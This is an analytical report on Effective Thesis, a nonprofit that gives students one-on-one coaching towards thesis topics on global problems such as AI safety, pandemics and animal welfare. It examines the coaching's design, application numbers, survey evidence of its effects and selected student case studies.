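# Effective Thesis Coaching: How It Works, Whom It Reaches and What Is Known of Its Effects

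## What Effective Thesis coaching is and how it works

Effective Thesis is a nonprofit that helps university students choose thesis topics relevant to large global problems, such as pandemics, the treatment of farmed animals, and the safety and governance of artificial intelligence. David Janku founded it in June 2017 with the support of the Czech Effective Altruism Association. Much of its money, staff and applicants have come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. For most of its history, its main service has been coaching. In a free one-on-one call, sometimes followed by others, a student and a coach discuss thesis topics and where a research career might lead. The coach is a staff member or a volunteer, and an academic at the student's university still supervises the thesis. When money ran short, Effective Thesis stopped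 taking new students for a time. It now offers the calls under the name "1:1 advising".

### Why the thesis

Most European universities require a thesis for every degree. Students spend hundreds of hours or more on it, and many struggle to find a subject. In a May 2018 post on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion board, Janku and Kulveit argued that offering these students good topics would produce extra research at little cost to EA funders and introduce supervisors to EA ideas. Some students might also keep working on the problem after graduating.

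In a 2019 forum discussion, *Has any of the students' research been used?*, a reader who had thought the project was meant to produce usable research asked whether any researcher, policymaker or charity had cited a student's work. Janku answered that he had promoted the project that way at first but had since made direct use of the research a lower priority. He thought steering someone's research career, or building skills for later work, was worth much more. He also said that many organisations were not ready to take help from students, and that a thesis usually took about seven months, by which time the help was less useful.

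By 2022, influencing whole research careers had become Effective Thesis' official ultimate goal. Its *Activities and Impact Evaluation, June 2021-June 2022* describes the thesis as the means to that goal. The organisation aimed at students who would probably become researchers anyway, most of them in ordinary academic posts. On this theory, coaching redirects some future researchers without increasing their number.

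One commenter on the 2018 post, who had supervised undergraduate economics dissertations at two English universities, objected to the change and argued for keeping a list of applied topics. The commenter suggested that students could estimate the cost-effectiveness of a charity programme or reanalyse data that an EA organisation had no time for, and the organisation could ignore the result if it was poor. This is a fair argument for valuing theses for the research they produce. Janku's preference for focusing on careers also assumes that a thesis topic has a lasting influence on what its writer does next.

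### Do researchers stay near their first topics?

For that premise Effective Thesis has relied on one study, which it cited in its *Impact Evaluation* (2021) and again the year after as "some evidence" that researchers do not diverge much from their initial topic. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, used papers that appeared in the journals of the American Physical Society between 1976 and 2009. Each paper carries subject codes, which sort into 67 main topics such as superconductivity or general relativity. For every physicist the authors averaged the codes of the first eight papers into one set of weights, $g_i$, and those of the last eight into another, $g_f$. They then measured the change of interest as

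$$J = 1 - \frac{g_i \cdot g_f}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_f\|}$$

A score of 0 means the physicist worked on the same topics in the same proportions at both ends of the record. A score of 1 means the two sets of papers share no topic. A physicist who starts with only one topic and ends up dividing the work equally between it and a second one scores about 0.29. Among the 14,715 physicists in the sample, the share at each score fell exponentially as the score rose. Most had moved little, and very few had changed topics completely. The pattern held with six or ten papers from each end instead of eight.

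Published physicists therefore tend to keep to their early topics, but thesis writers may not. The sample includes only people with at least sixteen papers in one publisher's journals, so it leaves out everyone who quit research after a degree or soon left physics, the groups in which one would expect to find topics that did not last. The eight papers at the start of a record can also run well past the doctorate, while many of the students whom Effective Thesis coaches are writing a bachelor's or master's thesis. The 67 topics are also broad, so a physicist can drop one question for an unrelated one within the same topic and score 0. A computer science student's move from ordinary machine learning to technical AI safety (research on making AI systems behave as intended) may well be a change of about that size.

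A more serious problem is that physicists' tendency to stay near their early topics does not show that changing a student's thesis topic would change their later research. Physicists may stay because those topics suit tastes and training they already had. If so, a coach who persuades a student to switch topics may change only the thesis. The study cannot settle this, because none of the physicists had their topic changed by an outsider. Jia and colleagues also found that physicists were more likely to publish on subjects they had studied recently than on ones from long ago, and that they tended not to return to their original subjects once they had moved on.

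Other research on careers gives less support to the premise. *Mapping Research Trajectories* (2022) found that a notable share of the researchers it followed changed focus in their early years, and suggests that they go through an orientation phase in which they are still looking for their area. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) reports that switching has become more common. If young researchers are still looking for their area, they are more likely to listen to a coach but less likely to keep following the advice.

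Effective Thesis has a better, narrower argument that concerns theses specifically. In a 2020 report on the previous year, it called the PhD a "lock-in point" in many disciplines, after which changing direction gets harder. The 2022 evaluation added that many people choose their PhD topic based on their master's thesis. Both claims are plausible, but the staff presented them as beliefs and gave no data.

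### From application to follow-up

The steps below are those Effective Thesis described before the pause. Students applied through an online form. On an older version of its site, Effective Thesis told them to apply about six months before starting the thesis or sending PhD applications. By then a student's circumstances have mostly settled, but the student has not yet committed to a question and has time to follow up ideas from the call.

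According to Effective Thesis' *Apply for coaching*, staff then chose whom to coach based on the applicant's interest in having a positive impact and whether staff thought they could help. They mainly took students who were considering research careers, though they encouraged others to try. They also welcomed people interested in topics outside the research directions, the problem areas Effective Thesis recommends for theses, but warned that they could help them less because they had mentors, potential supervisors and lists of open questions ready only for the recommended directions. Accepted applicants usually heard back within one to two weeks. The rest received reading and other resources.

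Staff matched each accepted student with a coach they thought was a good fit, and the two had a 30-minute call. The coach began with the student's goals and open questions. They could then discuss the likely impact of a piece of research, sources of funding, how to find a supervisor, or which of several research questions suited the student best. Many students had further calls, and coaches kept in touch by email. When student and coach settled on a topic within a recommended direction, the coach tried to introduce the student to a researcher or organisation working on the same problem. Effective Thesis did not help with the writing, but it invited students to an online community of people with similar aims and offered to help publish finished theses, on its own site if necessary.

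In the 2019 discussion, Janku gave two examples of how a coach narrows a topic. A philosophy student arrived with three ideas, all in global priorities research, the study of which problems deserve the most resources. The coach helped rank them and pick the one that best suited the student's situation. Another student had a single topic that was too broad, so the coach suggested an angle, a method, or one issue within it.

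A year earlier, Janku had described a more systematic approach for students with no topic in mind. A commenter had proposed drawing a grid, with current topics in the student's field along one side and important problems along the other, and looking for promising questions where they cross. Janku replied that this was the plan, but that coaches would do it for the student because they knew the range of EA research better than a student could. A mathematics student, for example, might end up with pandemic modelling as a topic.

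Coaches often could not turn a general direction into a specific thesis question. When Janku interviewed students from the first months of coaching, the main obstacle to changing their plans seemed to be that the coach's suggestion was not specific enough. His 2020 report therefore had coaches advise on the general direction and people with "local knowledge" of a field supply the specific question. Janku thought that students in the middle or later years of a PhD were often well placed to supply it.

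### Topics, experts and supervisors

A student could want three things from Effective Thesis, which handled each differently. The coach helped with the topic during the call itself. If the student wanted help from an expert, the coach introduced them to a researcher in the particular field. According to Effective Thesis's November 2021 overview of its services, the expert might then comment on a research proposal, hold one call, or mentor the student until the thesis was done.

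Students had to email potential supervisors, the academics who would be formally responsible for the thesis, without an introduction from Effective Thesis. From October 2021 it gave students access to a database of academics whom its staff considered suitable, and advice on how to choose among them and write to them. Students who had attended a coaching session got access automatically. Others had to apply, and staff turned away or questioned those who showed no interest in the recommended directions.

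Introductions to experts were also rarer than one might expect from descriptions of the service. Of the students Effective Thesis coached between June 2021 and June 2022, 24% were in contact with at least one expert through the programme. For most students that year, coaching consisted of a conversation with a generalist and some follow-up. Some of them presumably didn't need an expert, or had chosen a topic for which the programme had none. The staff gave the 24% figure when explaining which students they counted as "engaged" for their survey. They referred in the same sentence to both applicants and coached students, so it is risky to convert the percentage into a head count.

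### Can a small team advise everyone?

A commenter on Janku's 2019 report had wondered from the start how well a small team could advise many students from different disciplines. The results had gone better than the commenter expected, but they still asked what guidance would look like when the coach wasn't an expert on the student's topic. Janku answered that he usually tried to find a coach who knew the broader domain.

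That was a good answer in 2019, when the coaches were mostly researchers from the EA community who volunteered about an hour for each student, but it is weaker for the later programme. In November 2021 the coaching team had two heads of coaching and three volunteers, and that year's applicants came from almost 50 disciplines. Five people cannot know that many fields even broadly, so the specialist knowledge had to come from the experts, whom only a minority of students met.

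In the 2022 evaluation, staff named "suboptimal advice" as one of three ways they might do harm, along with crowding out similar projects and damaging EA's reputation. They listed several safeguards against bad advice: outside experts commented on the written guides, staff vetted experts before sending students to them, and the managers for coaching, content and outreach kept in regular touch with advisers in various fields. They also planned to spend more on their own training and to ask students about negative effects in the next survey. These measures protect the guides and introductions better than the coaching call, where nobody outside the organisation was checking what a coach told a student. For example, a student steered towards a topic that no one in the department can supervise would deal with the consequences for many months, and the coach might never hear of it.

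### From a list of topics to 1:1 advising

In the project's first year, before it offered coaching, Janku and a few volunteers ran a website where students could filter a list of thesis topics by discipline and interest. EA organisations proposed the topics and agreed to consult with students who chose them. This took about 1,500 hours of work and £5,400, and brought in twelve students. Some of the leading research organisations had no time to propose topics, so the list favoured those that did and included many topics on wild animal suffering. Many of the topics were too hard for a master's or even a doctoral thesis, or it was difficult to find a supervisor for them. Most students had never written a thesis, so they were also poorly placed to choose from a list. Janku and Kulveit therefore launched individual coaching in the spring of 2018, and a grant that August paid for a proper trial.

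Volunteers ran the programme until June 2021, when Effective Thesis made its first three hires, including a head of coaching. A year later it had six paid staff (about four full-time posts) and had added the supervisors database, a newsletter of research openings and a list of PhD funding. Joel Christoph, who became director in July 2023, reported that the team had since shrunk from the equivalent of 5.5 full-time posts to 1.75 for lack of funds.

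Christoph also wrote at that time that the organisation had coached more than 2,000 students one to one. In a funding appeal in late 2024, Christoph gave the number as over 500. The Effective Thesis site now lists 500 students coached and 2,000 "supported", so the larger figure probably included people who had used any of its services.

Effective Thesis blamed the pause on "funding constraints" and sent students to outside coaches in the meantime. One, AI Safety Quest, gives free advising calls to people who want to study or work on AI safety. The others were a materials scientist who coached thesis writing, a mentoring scheme for people from underrepresented backgrounds, and a career coach who charged on a sliding scale after a free first session. There was also a chatbot, the "AI Thesis Mentor", for students who paid for ChatGPT. Apart from AI Safety Quest, few of these could have advised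 a student on which AI safety question was worth a thesis.

The calls returned in 2025 as "1:1 Mentorship and Coaching". Effective Thesis' *Key Services* recommended them to self-directed students close to graduation and promised to match each student directly with an expert mentor, who might also act as a formal supervisor. The current version, as described in Effective Thesis' *1:1 Advising* in May 2026, is broader. A student usually gets one virtual call, with regular check-ins if both sides want them. Matching takes two to three weeks, depending on who is free. Students can request a particular expert, but the match isn't guaranteed. Advisers now also give feedback on research design and writing, which the older programme had ruled out. Recent graduates may apply for career advice, and the service is still free. The organisation also runs an 8-week Accelerator and a set of Fellowships.

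The expert network has grown to more than 165 advisers, by the organisation's count, but some entries are out of date. In May 2026 the advising page still listed featured expert Cassidy Nelson as co-lead of biosecurity at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. This suggests that nobody had reviewed the list for about two years, although students rely on it to request experts by name.

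Applications appear to be open. In November 2025, Effective Thesis was telling students who finish the Accelerator that they could book advising sessions with the team, and in May 2026 the advising page had an "Apply Today" button. The old *Apply for coaching* page caused some confusion because in January 2026 it still said new applications were on hold, next to a link to the new service.

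## Who applies, and how many choose AI safety or other areas

Effective Thesis' published application counts run from August 2018 to June 2022. Janku received 111 applications in the first five months of the coaching trial and 173 in 2019. Effective Thesis counted 174 in 2020, when it was reorganising and did little promotion. Between June 2021 and June 2022, 294 students applied for coaching.

Effective Thesis presented the last figure as a 69% increase on the year before, but after three years, and with paid staff, the programme was attracting only slightly more applications a month than during its trial. It received about 22 a month during the trial, 14 or 15 a month in 2019 and 2020, and about 25 a month in 2021-22.

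The baseline for the 69% is also doubtful. The 2021 evaluation gives 174 as the count for the calendar year 2020, but the next year's evaluation gives the same number for June 2020-June 2021. In the later evaluation, staff also report a 188% rise from "the whole of 2020" to 501 applicants for all services, which is correct only if the 2020 figure is 174. The number therefore probably belongs to the calendar year, in which case the comparison skips the first five months of 2021.

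### How many applicants got coaching

In 2019, 67 of the 173 applicants (39%) used the coaching advice and gave Janku a final interview about what it had done for them. Another 14 (8%) stopped replying. The remaining 92 (53%) were people he could not help or whose applications were very poor. He did not count these two groups separately, so the figures don't show how many strong applicants the service was unable to help.

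During the trial, about a third of applicants had each of the same three outcomes. In 2019, the share who lost contact fell sharply, while the share who got no help rose. Janku may have become stricter about whom he took on and so lost contact with fewer students later.

The only figure for the total number of people coached is a round "over 500", from Joel Christoph's late-2024 appeal. The Effective Thesis site still listed "500+" in November 2026, although the calls had restarted by then. Probably nobody had updated it, since the three other totals beside it match those on an older Effective Thesis page, *Our Mission*.

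The application counts make the figure of 500 believable. Effective Thesis had received about 500 applications by mid-2021 and received 294 in the following year, or roughly 800 in all. Christoph's original figure of 2,000 would have required at least 1,200 more within about two years.

### Students and their ties to effective altruism

In 2019, 42% of applicants were master's students, 27% were undergraduates and 11% were PhD students, and the rest did not give their level. In 2020 undergraduates were the largest group, at 39%. By 2021-22 most applicants were studying for a master's or a PhD. Staff welcomed that change because they see the PhD as the stage when people become locked into a research direction.

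About 60% of applicants in both 2020 and 2021-22 came from the EU, the UK or the US. In 2021-22, 45% came from the five countries with the most people in EA, compared with 69% of the EA community, so the programme drew on a wider range of countries than the movement did. The share of applicants from the world's top 100 universities fell from 38% in 2019 to 29% in 2020 and 24% in 2021-22. Staff used a different ranking for the last figure, which may explain some of the drop.

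The programme was much less successful at reaching people outside EA. About 60% of the 2021-22 applicants were already "considerably engaged", which Effective Thesis defined as having spent significant time on EA content and in the community. About a third had spent at most a few hours on EA. At least half of all applicants had heard of the programme through EA conferences, student groups, the EA Forum or 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in the movement. Staff concluded that they were "acting as an internal service for the EA community" and said they had hoped for more newcomers.

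In 2019 Janku wanted to keep promoting coaching mainly within EA, whose members seemed to benefit most. A year later he argued for concentrating on people outside the movement or at its edges. He thought coaching added less for deeply involved members because they could get similarly good advice from people they already knew. A commenter agreed, adding that a student who would never visit an EA group might still want help with a thesis, learn about the movement that way, and later do useful work outside research.

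But Effective Thesis had trouble finding such students. In its first year it advertised outside the movement, using free Google advertising worth up to $10,000 a month. Janku and Kulveit reported in *Effective Thesis project review* that after several months the adverts had not brought in any students who wanted to work on a listed topic. When Janku promoted the new coaching at EA events and through student groups, many more people applied, and about a third of them did not know EA. Effective Thesis estimated that by 2020 the share of newcomers had fallen to about 17%. The estimate is rough because nearly half of that year's applicants had not said how well they knew EA, so staff had to guess from how they had found the programme.

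Newcomers who did apply often dropped out early. In the 2021 evaluation, 47% of applicants new to EA dropped out before the first call, compared with 26% of all applicants. Newcomers made up about a quarter of applicants, which implies a dropout rate of about 19% among the rest. Newcomers were therefore roughly two and a half times as likely to drop out.

Effective Thesis suggested that newcomers may lack the commitment needed to redirect a whole career around EA principles. That may be true, but these students left before any coach had discussed their careers with them. Some may have wanted ordinary thesis help, or had no plans to do research. Janku had noticed in the trial that students who did not intend to become researchers also dropped out more often, and the published figures do not separate them from newcomers to EA. If he was right that coaching benefits people outside EA most, the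 programme was losing many of the students it could have helped most.

### How many were interested in AI

Depending on the year and on who is counted, the share of applicants interested in AI ranges from 9% to 37%.

| Group | Number of people | Share interested in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 applicants with a known interest | 79 | 37% |
| All 2019 applicants | 173 | at least 17% |
| 2020 applicants | 174 | 13% to 23% |
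| All applicants up to mid-2021 | about 500 | 9% to 15% |

Janku knew the interests of 79 of the students who applied in 2019. Technical AI safety was the most common, with 16 students, followed by animal welfare with 15. Thirteen were interested in AI governance (research on the laws, policies and institutions that steer how AI is built and used) and 12 in global priorities research. No other area had more than six. Assuming that Janku counted nobody in both AI areas, they had 29 students together, which is 37% of the 79 and 17% of everyone who applied.

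Janku did not say who the 79 were, so it is unclear which figure is more useful. Their number is close to the 81 applicants who got past the first stage that year, so he may have learned most of the interests by dealing with the students. If so, the 37% describes the students the programme took on, and the 17% is a minimum for applicants in general, since some of the other 94 were presumably interested in AI too.

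In 2020, Effective Thesis put 13% of applicants under "AI safety/governance" and 10% under "AI Governance/Policy". The total share interested in AI was 23% if each student had only one label, but could be as low as 13% if staff could give a student both. For all applicants up to mid-2021, the figures for the two labels were 9% and 6%. The share interested in technical AI safety can't be worked out from these figures, because the first label combines it with governance.

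The other areas were smaller in 2020, except for global priorities research at 11%. Improving institutional decision-making had 6%, animal welfare 5% and biosecurity 4%. The published shares for that year add up to 49%, so about half of the applicants had some other interest or none on record. The true AI share could therefore be higher than the table shows, as in 2019.

Effective Thesis published the research interests of the 2021-22 applicants only as a chart, with no percentages in the text. Students could choose several areas and staff counted every choice, so the results are not comparable with the earlier ones, and adding technical AI safety to AI governance would count some people twice. The evaluation mentions a noticeable rise in computer science students, from 6% in 2020, and a fall in philosophy students. These changes could reflect a growing interest in AI, but they are weak evidence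 of it, because computer science students had made up almost 10% of applicants in 2019 and many people who work on AI governance come from law or political science.

### From an interest to a thesis and a job

An interest stated on an application form shows what a student was considering before speaking to a coach. Many applicants want help deciding, so a student who names AI safety may well end up writing about pandemics, or the reverse. A finished thesis is better evidence because it represents months of work on one question, though the student may still take an unrelated job.

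Effective Thesis has compared applicants' answers on whether they wanted to become researchers with what they did later. The comparison covered people whose thesis deadline or graduation was more than a year in the past. Of those who had said yes on the application form, 33% were still on track for a research career, 40% were not, and staff could not tell for the rest. Of those who had said no, 6% were on track, but staff did not know the outcome for more than half of that group. The answers were clearly related to later outcomes, but they were a poor guide to what any one student would do. There is no similar comparison for students who named AI safety.

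When Janku and Kulveit reviewed the project in 2018, coaching had not yet produced any results, but they had interviewed two students who had finished theses on the project's listed topics. Both had written about AI safety and were looking for work in the field. The students had also taken advice from 80,000 Hours and been in contact with other EA organisations, so Janku and Kulveit could not say how much the theses had influenced their plans.

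Effective Thesis' *Finished Theses* lists 29 theses by coached students. Six are in "foundational research", mostly philosophy about moral uncertainty and the value of the long-term future. AI safety and policy, altruistic decision-making, and global health and development have four each. Five concern animals, including one on cultured meat, and the other six deal with pandemics, nuclear weapons and other large-scale risks.

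The four AI theses make up 14% of the list. One, by the computer scientist Stephen Casper, is about attacks on AI systems trained by trial and error, and another is about the international governance of AI. A third, in sociology, is about whether there are universal values with which researchers could align AI. The fourth is about a method for training image-recognition models, and its title does not mention safety. Two more AI theses, one on governing autonomous weapons and one on AI in nuclear command and control, appear under other headings. Counting them raises the share to 21%.

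Effective Thesis chose which theses to display, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for all coached students. An earlier version of its home page said it had influenced over 200 theses, about seven times the 29 it lists. The list could easily be missing students who published their AI work elsewhere or were still writing a PhD. Effective Thesis' *Success Stories* gives 19 thesis titles, three of them under AI, but it is not an independent check because all 19 are among the 29.

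It is unclear whether many students gave up on AI between applying and finishing, because Effective Thesis has not published records that make it possible to follow the same students from application to thesis. Comparing the 14% with the 37% in the table suggests that many did. Comparing it with all applicants up to mid-2021, of whom 9% to 15% had an AI interest on record, suggests no such loss.

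Effective Thesis also has not published the share of coached students who worked in each area. Its undated page *Our Impact* lists AI safety and ethics first among six "areas of impact" but gives no number of students or theses for any of them. Two of the six, climate change and sustainable development, are not headings on the list of finished theses, so the six areas are not a breakdown of that list either.

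The mix has probably also changed since 2022. Christoph wrote in a discussion of a funding proposal that a separate organisation, Vegan Thesis, had taken over most of the animal welfare projects from August 2023. Animal welfare was one of the largest interests in 2019, so this move would raise the share of students working on AI even if their number stayed the same.

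## What students say the coaching did for them

Effective Thesis has asked students about its coaching in interviews soon after the call, on a form sent after the thesis deadline, and on another form a year later. In 2022 it also ran a single survey of users of all its services. Most of the questions were about how useful the help was and how likely the student would have been to reach the same outcome without it. That likelihood is used to work out what the organisation calls counterfactual value, the part of a benefit that the student would not have had without Effective Thesis.

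| Survey | Group | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, August 2018 to January 2019 | 111 applicants | about 37 | about 33% |
| Interviews, 2019 | 173 applicants | about 67 | 39% |
| Form after the thesis deadline, up to mid-2021 | about 104 students | 44 | 42% |
| Form a year later, up to mid-2021 | about 100 students | 15 | 15% |
| 2022 user survey, coaching only | 375 applicants | 72 | 19% |

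### Interviews soon after the call

Students whom Janku interviewed during the coaching trial rated its usefulness at 7.3 out of 10 on average. They estimated its counterfactual influence on their decisions about study, research or career at about 50%. A third mainly appreciated advice on a general research direction, a third advice on academic careers, and a third help with a topic they already had. Their plans changed most often because they got a specific topic idea, some reading to start from or a direction within their own discipline, or because they learned that a thesis could address an EA problem.

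Janku founded the programme he was asking about, so students may have been reluctant to tell him it hadn't helped them. He did press them on their scores, asking why they had said 8 and not 6 or 10.

His notes in Effective Thesis' interview script show how unreliable some of the scores were. One student said he would always rate his topic's impact at 9 out of 10, because he would switch as soon as he heard of a better one. Another thought a single thesis makes so little difference to the world that any topic deserved a 1. This affected the next question, which asked how likely students had been to choose "that high impact topic" before they found Effective Thesis. Someone with a mediocre topic could truthfully answer that they would probably have found it alone. Janku wondered whether this was a problem, since a mediocre topic is a failure for the programme whoever thought of it. That is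 a fair way to score the programme, but the answers then mix the quality of the topic with the influence of the coach.

A forum reader asked Janku why only a third of students had mainly valued advice on research direction, which professors and careers offices could not easily give. He suggested that some students might have got equally good career advice at their university but credited Effective Thesis because they heard it from the programme first. In his estimates, he usually assigned the programme less influence when the main benefit was career advice or help with the student's existing topic.

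The 2019 interviews had similar results, though Effective Thesis published no breakdown. More students than before valued help finding a specific topic, but so many still named something else that Janku doubted whether topic choice was the main service students needed.

### After the thesis

By 2021 Effective Thesis was sending students a written form in the month after their thesis or graduation deadline. About a third of the 44 who answered (roughly 15) said its main value had been a new topic or a change of direction. More than half of those (at least eight) put the chance that they would have changed direction anyway at 40% or lower. About 20% of students said new contacts were the main benefit they would not otherwise have had. Others mentioned career advice or help refining their own idea.

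These eight or more students are the best survey evidence that coaching works as its founders intended. They make up 18% of those who replied and 8% of those who received the form. Even they thought they might have changed direction without help. If all eight put the chance of that at exactly 40%, their estimates imply that Effective Thesis caused about five of the changes. The results don't reflect the most recent improvements to the service, because most respondents had applied in 2019 or 2020.

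A year after the deadline, students received a second form about their careers. Twelve of the 15 respondents answered the question about what had influenced a change in their career path, and four of them gave Effective Thesis more than half the credit. Twelve answers from a random sample would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 14% to 61%, and these 12 were not a random sample. The four made up about 4% of the people who received the form. Effective Thesis wrote that there was too little data to draw conclusions.

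Effective Thesis then decided to focus later follow-ups on students for whom it had already found some effect, using personal emails and calls. This is a sensible way to collect detailed stories, but it would also raise the response rate and the share of favourable answers even if the coaching did not improve.

### The 2022 survey

In June and July 2022, Effective Thesis staff surveyed 549 people who had used the organisation's services in the past year, or had used them earlier and had a thesis deadline in that year. Its *Activities and Impact Evaluation* reports 97 replies (18%). The coaching results come from 72 respondents, all of whom had applied for coaching, but the evaluation does not give the number who had a call. Only 32 of the 72 had submitted a thesis.

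Respondents rated how much Effective Thesis had helped them in several areas. Where they found it very helpful, they also estimated how likely they would have been to get the same value elsewhere. New contacts and career advice ranked above help with choosing or refining a topic. This surprised the staff, who considered topic choice an important part of coaching. They were also a little surprised that students only occasionally valued help with supervisors or funding, since coaches often discussed both.

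Effective Thesis published the ratings as charts and gave no values in the text. Readers can therefore rank the benefits from the text, but can't tell how much higher students rated contacts than help with topics.

Students may have rated topic help lower because of when they were asked. Forty of the 72 respondents had not submitted a thesis, and some may not have settled on a topic. A student notices a new contact or career advice immediately, but may need months of work to find out whether a topic was a good choice. The evaluation does not give separate ratings from the 32 who had submitted, which would have helped to test this explanation.

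Respondents were also rating Effective Thesis as a whole, and many used more than one of its services. The 97 respondents included 72 coaching applicants, 47 newsletter subscribers, 37 members of the online community and 25 users of the supervisors database, an average of nearly two services each. Career advice and contacts also came first among community members and database users, but these groups overlap with the coaching applicants, so some of the agreement probably comes from counting the same people's answers more than once. Newsletter subscribers instead credited Effective Thesis with research opportunities they would not have found elsewhere.

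Students who reported a wider network may not have met anyone new. Most community members who replied had made no new connections through the platform. Staff suggested that some database users might count seeing a list of potential supervisors as expanding their network. Only about a quarter of coached students were in contact with an expert that year, so for many of the others the new contact may have been their coach.

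### The supervisors database

Of the 25 respondents who had used the supervisors database, two found someone through it, one a PhD supervisor and the other a mentor for work unrelated to a thesis. Users rated the database moderately useful overall, but those who had found Effective Thesis very helpful in finding a supervisor mostly thought they could have got that help elsewhere. Staff called this "striking", since the database was meant for finding supervisors.

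Two out of 25 is a poor result, but the database was only eight or nine months old at the time of the survey, and finding a PhD supervisor can easily take longer than that. Coached students got access without asking for it, and staff did not track usage, so some of the 25 may hardly have used it. The database was more useful to the organisers of research training programmes, who reported using it to find between 5% and 30% of the mentors they needed.

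These results are some evidence that respondents answered honestly, since people who only wanted to please Effective Thesis would have praised the supervisors database too. Respondents were also unenthusiastic about its list of PhD funding. Most of the eight who had applied for something on the list thought they would have heard of that funding anyway.

### Who answers, and what they can know

In its 2021 evaluation, Effective Thesis assumed that "mostly people who were more engaged and happier with our services" had filled in the form, and warned against extrapolating to everyone else. It guessed that it had had little impact on the students who did not reply. If so, the eight students who changed direction are close to the full number, and 8% is a better estimate than 18%. But Effective Thesis also noted that some of the students it had helped most did not return the later form, so 8% may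 be somewhat low.

A year later, staff tried to correct for the bias by calculating an "engaged response rate", the response rate among people who had used a service more actively. For coaching, that meant applicants in contact with at least one expert. The rate was 21.6%, only slightly above the overall 18%, which is mild evidence that active users were not much keener to reply. But the bias that matters most is any difference in reply rates between satisfied and dissatisfied students, and a student can meet an expert and still find the conversation useless. The new rate also doesn't change whose answers are in the results. Effective Thesis used it to scale up its count of successes, despite its earlier warning.

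Students have to guess what they would have done without coaching, and more replies would not solve that problem. A student who was already moving towards AI safety may remember the call as the turning point because it was the only conversation with a specific date. Another may come to see the coach's suggestion as their own idea and give the programme too little credit. Nobody can tell from the forms which error is more common.

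The usual remedy is a comparison group, but none of these surveys has one. A Duke University advising study in autumn 2023 did include one. About half of its 217 first-year students were randomly chosen to receive encouragement and incentives to attend an extra meeting with their adviser, while the rest had advising as usual. The extra meeting significantly improved students' reports of their advising. But only 28% of students completed any survey after a meeting and 29% completed the end-of-year survey, so random assignment did not solve the problem of missing replies.

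Effective Thesis could partly avoid that problem by using a lottery to decide which suitable applicants are offered calls, then later looking up everyone's thesis titles, so that students wouldn't need to reply. The main obstacle is the number of students needed. Suppose a fifth of applicants would choose a recommended topic without coaching, and coaching raises that by eight percentage points. Detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 450 students in each group, or three years of applicants at the 2021-22 rate.

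### If contacts matter more than topics

The organisation's case for coaching is that a new thesis topic leads to a different research career. If students mainly get contacts and career advice, that argument does not apply to most of them. Staff said the 2022 result was consistent with the coaching's design, and the 2021 evaluation had already treated introductions and help with supervisors as indirect influences on topic choice. This view has some merit, because a student who wants to work on AI safety but knows nobody in the field may give up and write about something else, and an introduction could prevent that.

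Coaching, then, mostly keeps interested students on their path and only sometimes redirects them. Its added value is also easier to doubt, because most applicants were already considerably engaged with EA, and the EA community provides the same kind of contacts and advice.

The 2021 and 2022 results are compatible, because the first concerned each student's main benefit and the second rated every benefit separately. Most students could rate contacts above topic help while a minority changed direction because of the coaching. The earlier interviews had suggested the same, and the 2021 evaluation found that help with topic choice seemed to have the most counterfactual impact. The original reasoning therefore still holds for a minority, perhaps one student in twelve, while the typical student seems to get more ordinary help. High average ratings for contacts and advice are not evidence that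 coaching redirects careers. To test whether contacts and advice matter in some other way, Effective Thesis would need to check whether students who valued an introduction were more likely to stay in the field, but it has not published ratings alongside later careers.

### Nothing comparable since 2022

Effective Thesis planned to repeat the 2022 survey every year, but it does not appear to have published another. The latest impact evaluation listed on the EA Forum's *Effective Thesis* page dates from August 2022. The planned question about harmful effects therefore has no published answers.

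The figure of 200 influenced theses, which Christoph also used in late 2024 without explaining the count, cannot come from the published surveys. The 2021 form received 44 replies, and 32 of the coaching applicants who answered in 2022 had submitted a thesis, so the two surveys could account for at most 76 theses.

There also seems to be no published survey of students who have had calls since the service returned in 2025. Effective Thesis advertises a recent rating of 9.5 out of 10 for likelihood to recommend, but this comes from participants in the Accelerator, a group programme. On the organisation's website, Annika Martin, who graduated in February 2025, writes that guidance from Effective Thesis during a master's thesis "really helped me find my direction". Martin is now the organisation's head of applications and operations.

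## Individual students' stories and the estimates built on them

Effective Thesis bases its main impact estimates on a short list of students rather than on average survey scores. Its staff assume that most of the programme's effect comes from a few people, so they collect the stories of the students they think they helped most. They now call these "high-impact cases" and treat the list as a good proxy for most of what the organisation achieves.

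### How staff choose the cases

In 2022 Effective Thesis chose cases by how much it had influenced the student and how promising the student's path looked, based on the importance of the topic and the student's aptitude for research. Staff found candidates through the survey and personal contacts. They also compared lists of prize-winners, fellows and grant recipients with their database, and asked the people they recognised how much difference the organisation had made. Several team members checked the new cases against the previous year's to keep the standard the same.

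A short-term case is a student who got an immediate benefit, such as a new research focus, a mentor or funding. A long-term case is a student whose path still seems to reflect the help at least nine months after graduation. Staff leave out people whose later choices, such as moving to a different cause, make lasting influence unlikely.

Staff look for the largest absolute gain, so helping an outstanding student slightly can count for more than changing an average student's direction completely. The results therefore depend heavily on how staff rate a student's promise, and these staff are assessing the success of their own programme.

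### Four students

In 2019, a pure mathematics graduate of the University of Sydney applied to Effective Thesis for help in deciding what to do next. The student had an average mark of 96.6 out of 100 and a published paper. According to Effective Thesis, coaching included reading on AI safety and global priorities research, and conversations with researchers at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford research centre. After trying some AI safety research, the student preferred global priorities research and chose postgraduate study in economics as preparation for it. The student estimated that there was about an 80% chance they would have stayed in pure mathematics without Effective Thesis, and said the programme "forced me to spend a lot of time thinking".

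This is the kind of change the founders hoped for, though the published account ends with the decision to study economics.

Another mathematics student, who applied in 2018, already planned a master's thesis on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The student could not find a suitable supervisor at the university, so the coach took on that role. The student later co-wrote an alignment paper with the coach's guidance and applied for PhDs to continue in AI safety. Coaching did not change the topic, but without a supervisor the student might have had to drop it. A coach could fill this role only because many early volunteers were researchers.

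The third student was taking a master's in mathematical logic and computer science and held a scholarship for the top 0.5% of German students. This student was also interested in alignment before the call, but told Effective Thesis that the programme had been a real encouragement to pursue it because there seemed to be a supportive community. The coach suggested the PIBBSS fellowship, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, and the student got in. The student rated the help with finding research opportunities 10 out of 10 and estimated an 80% chance that they would not have got it elsewhere. Admission to the fellowship is independent evidence of the student's ability, but the student's estimate is the only evidence that it depended on the coaching. The student was already interested in alignment and could have heard of the fellowship in other ways.

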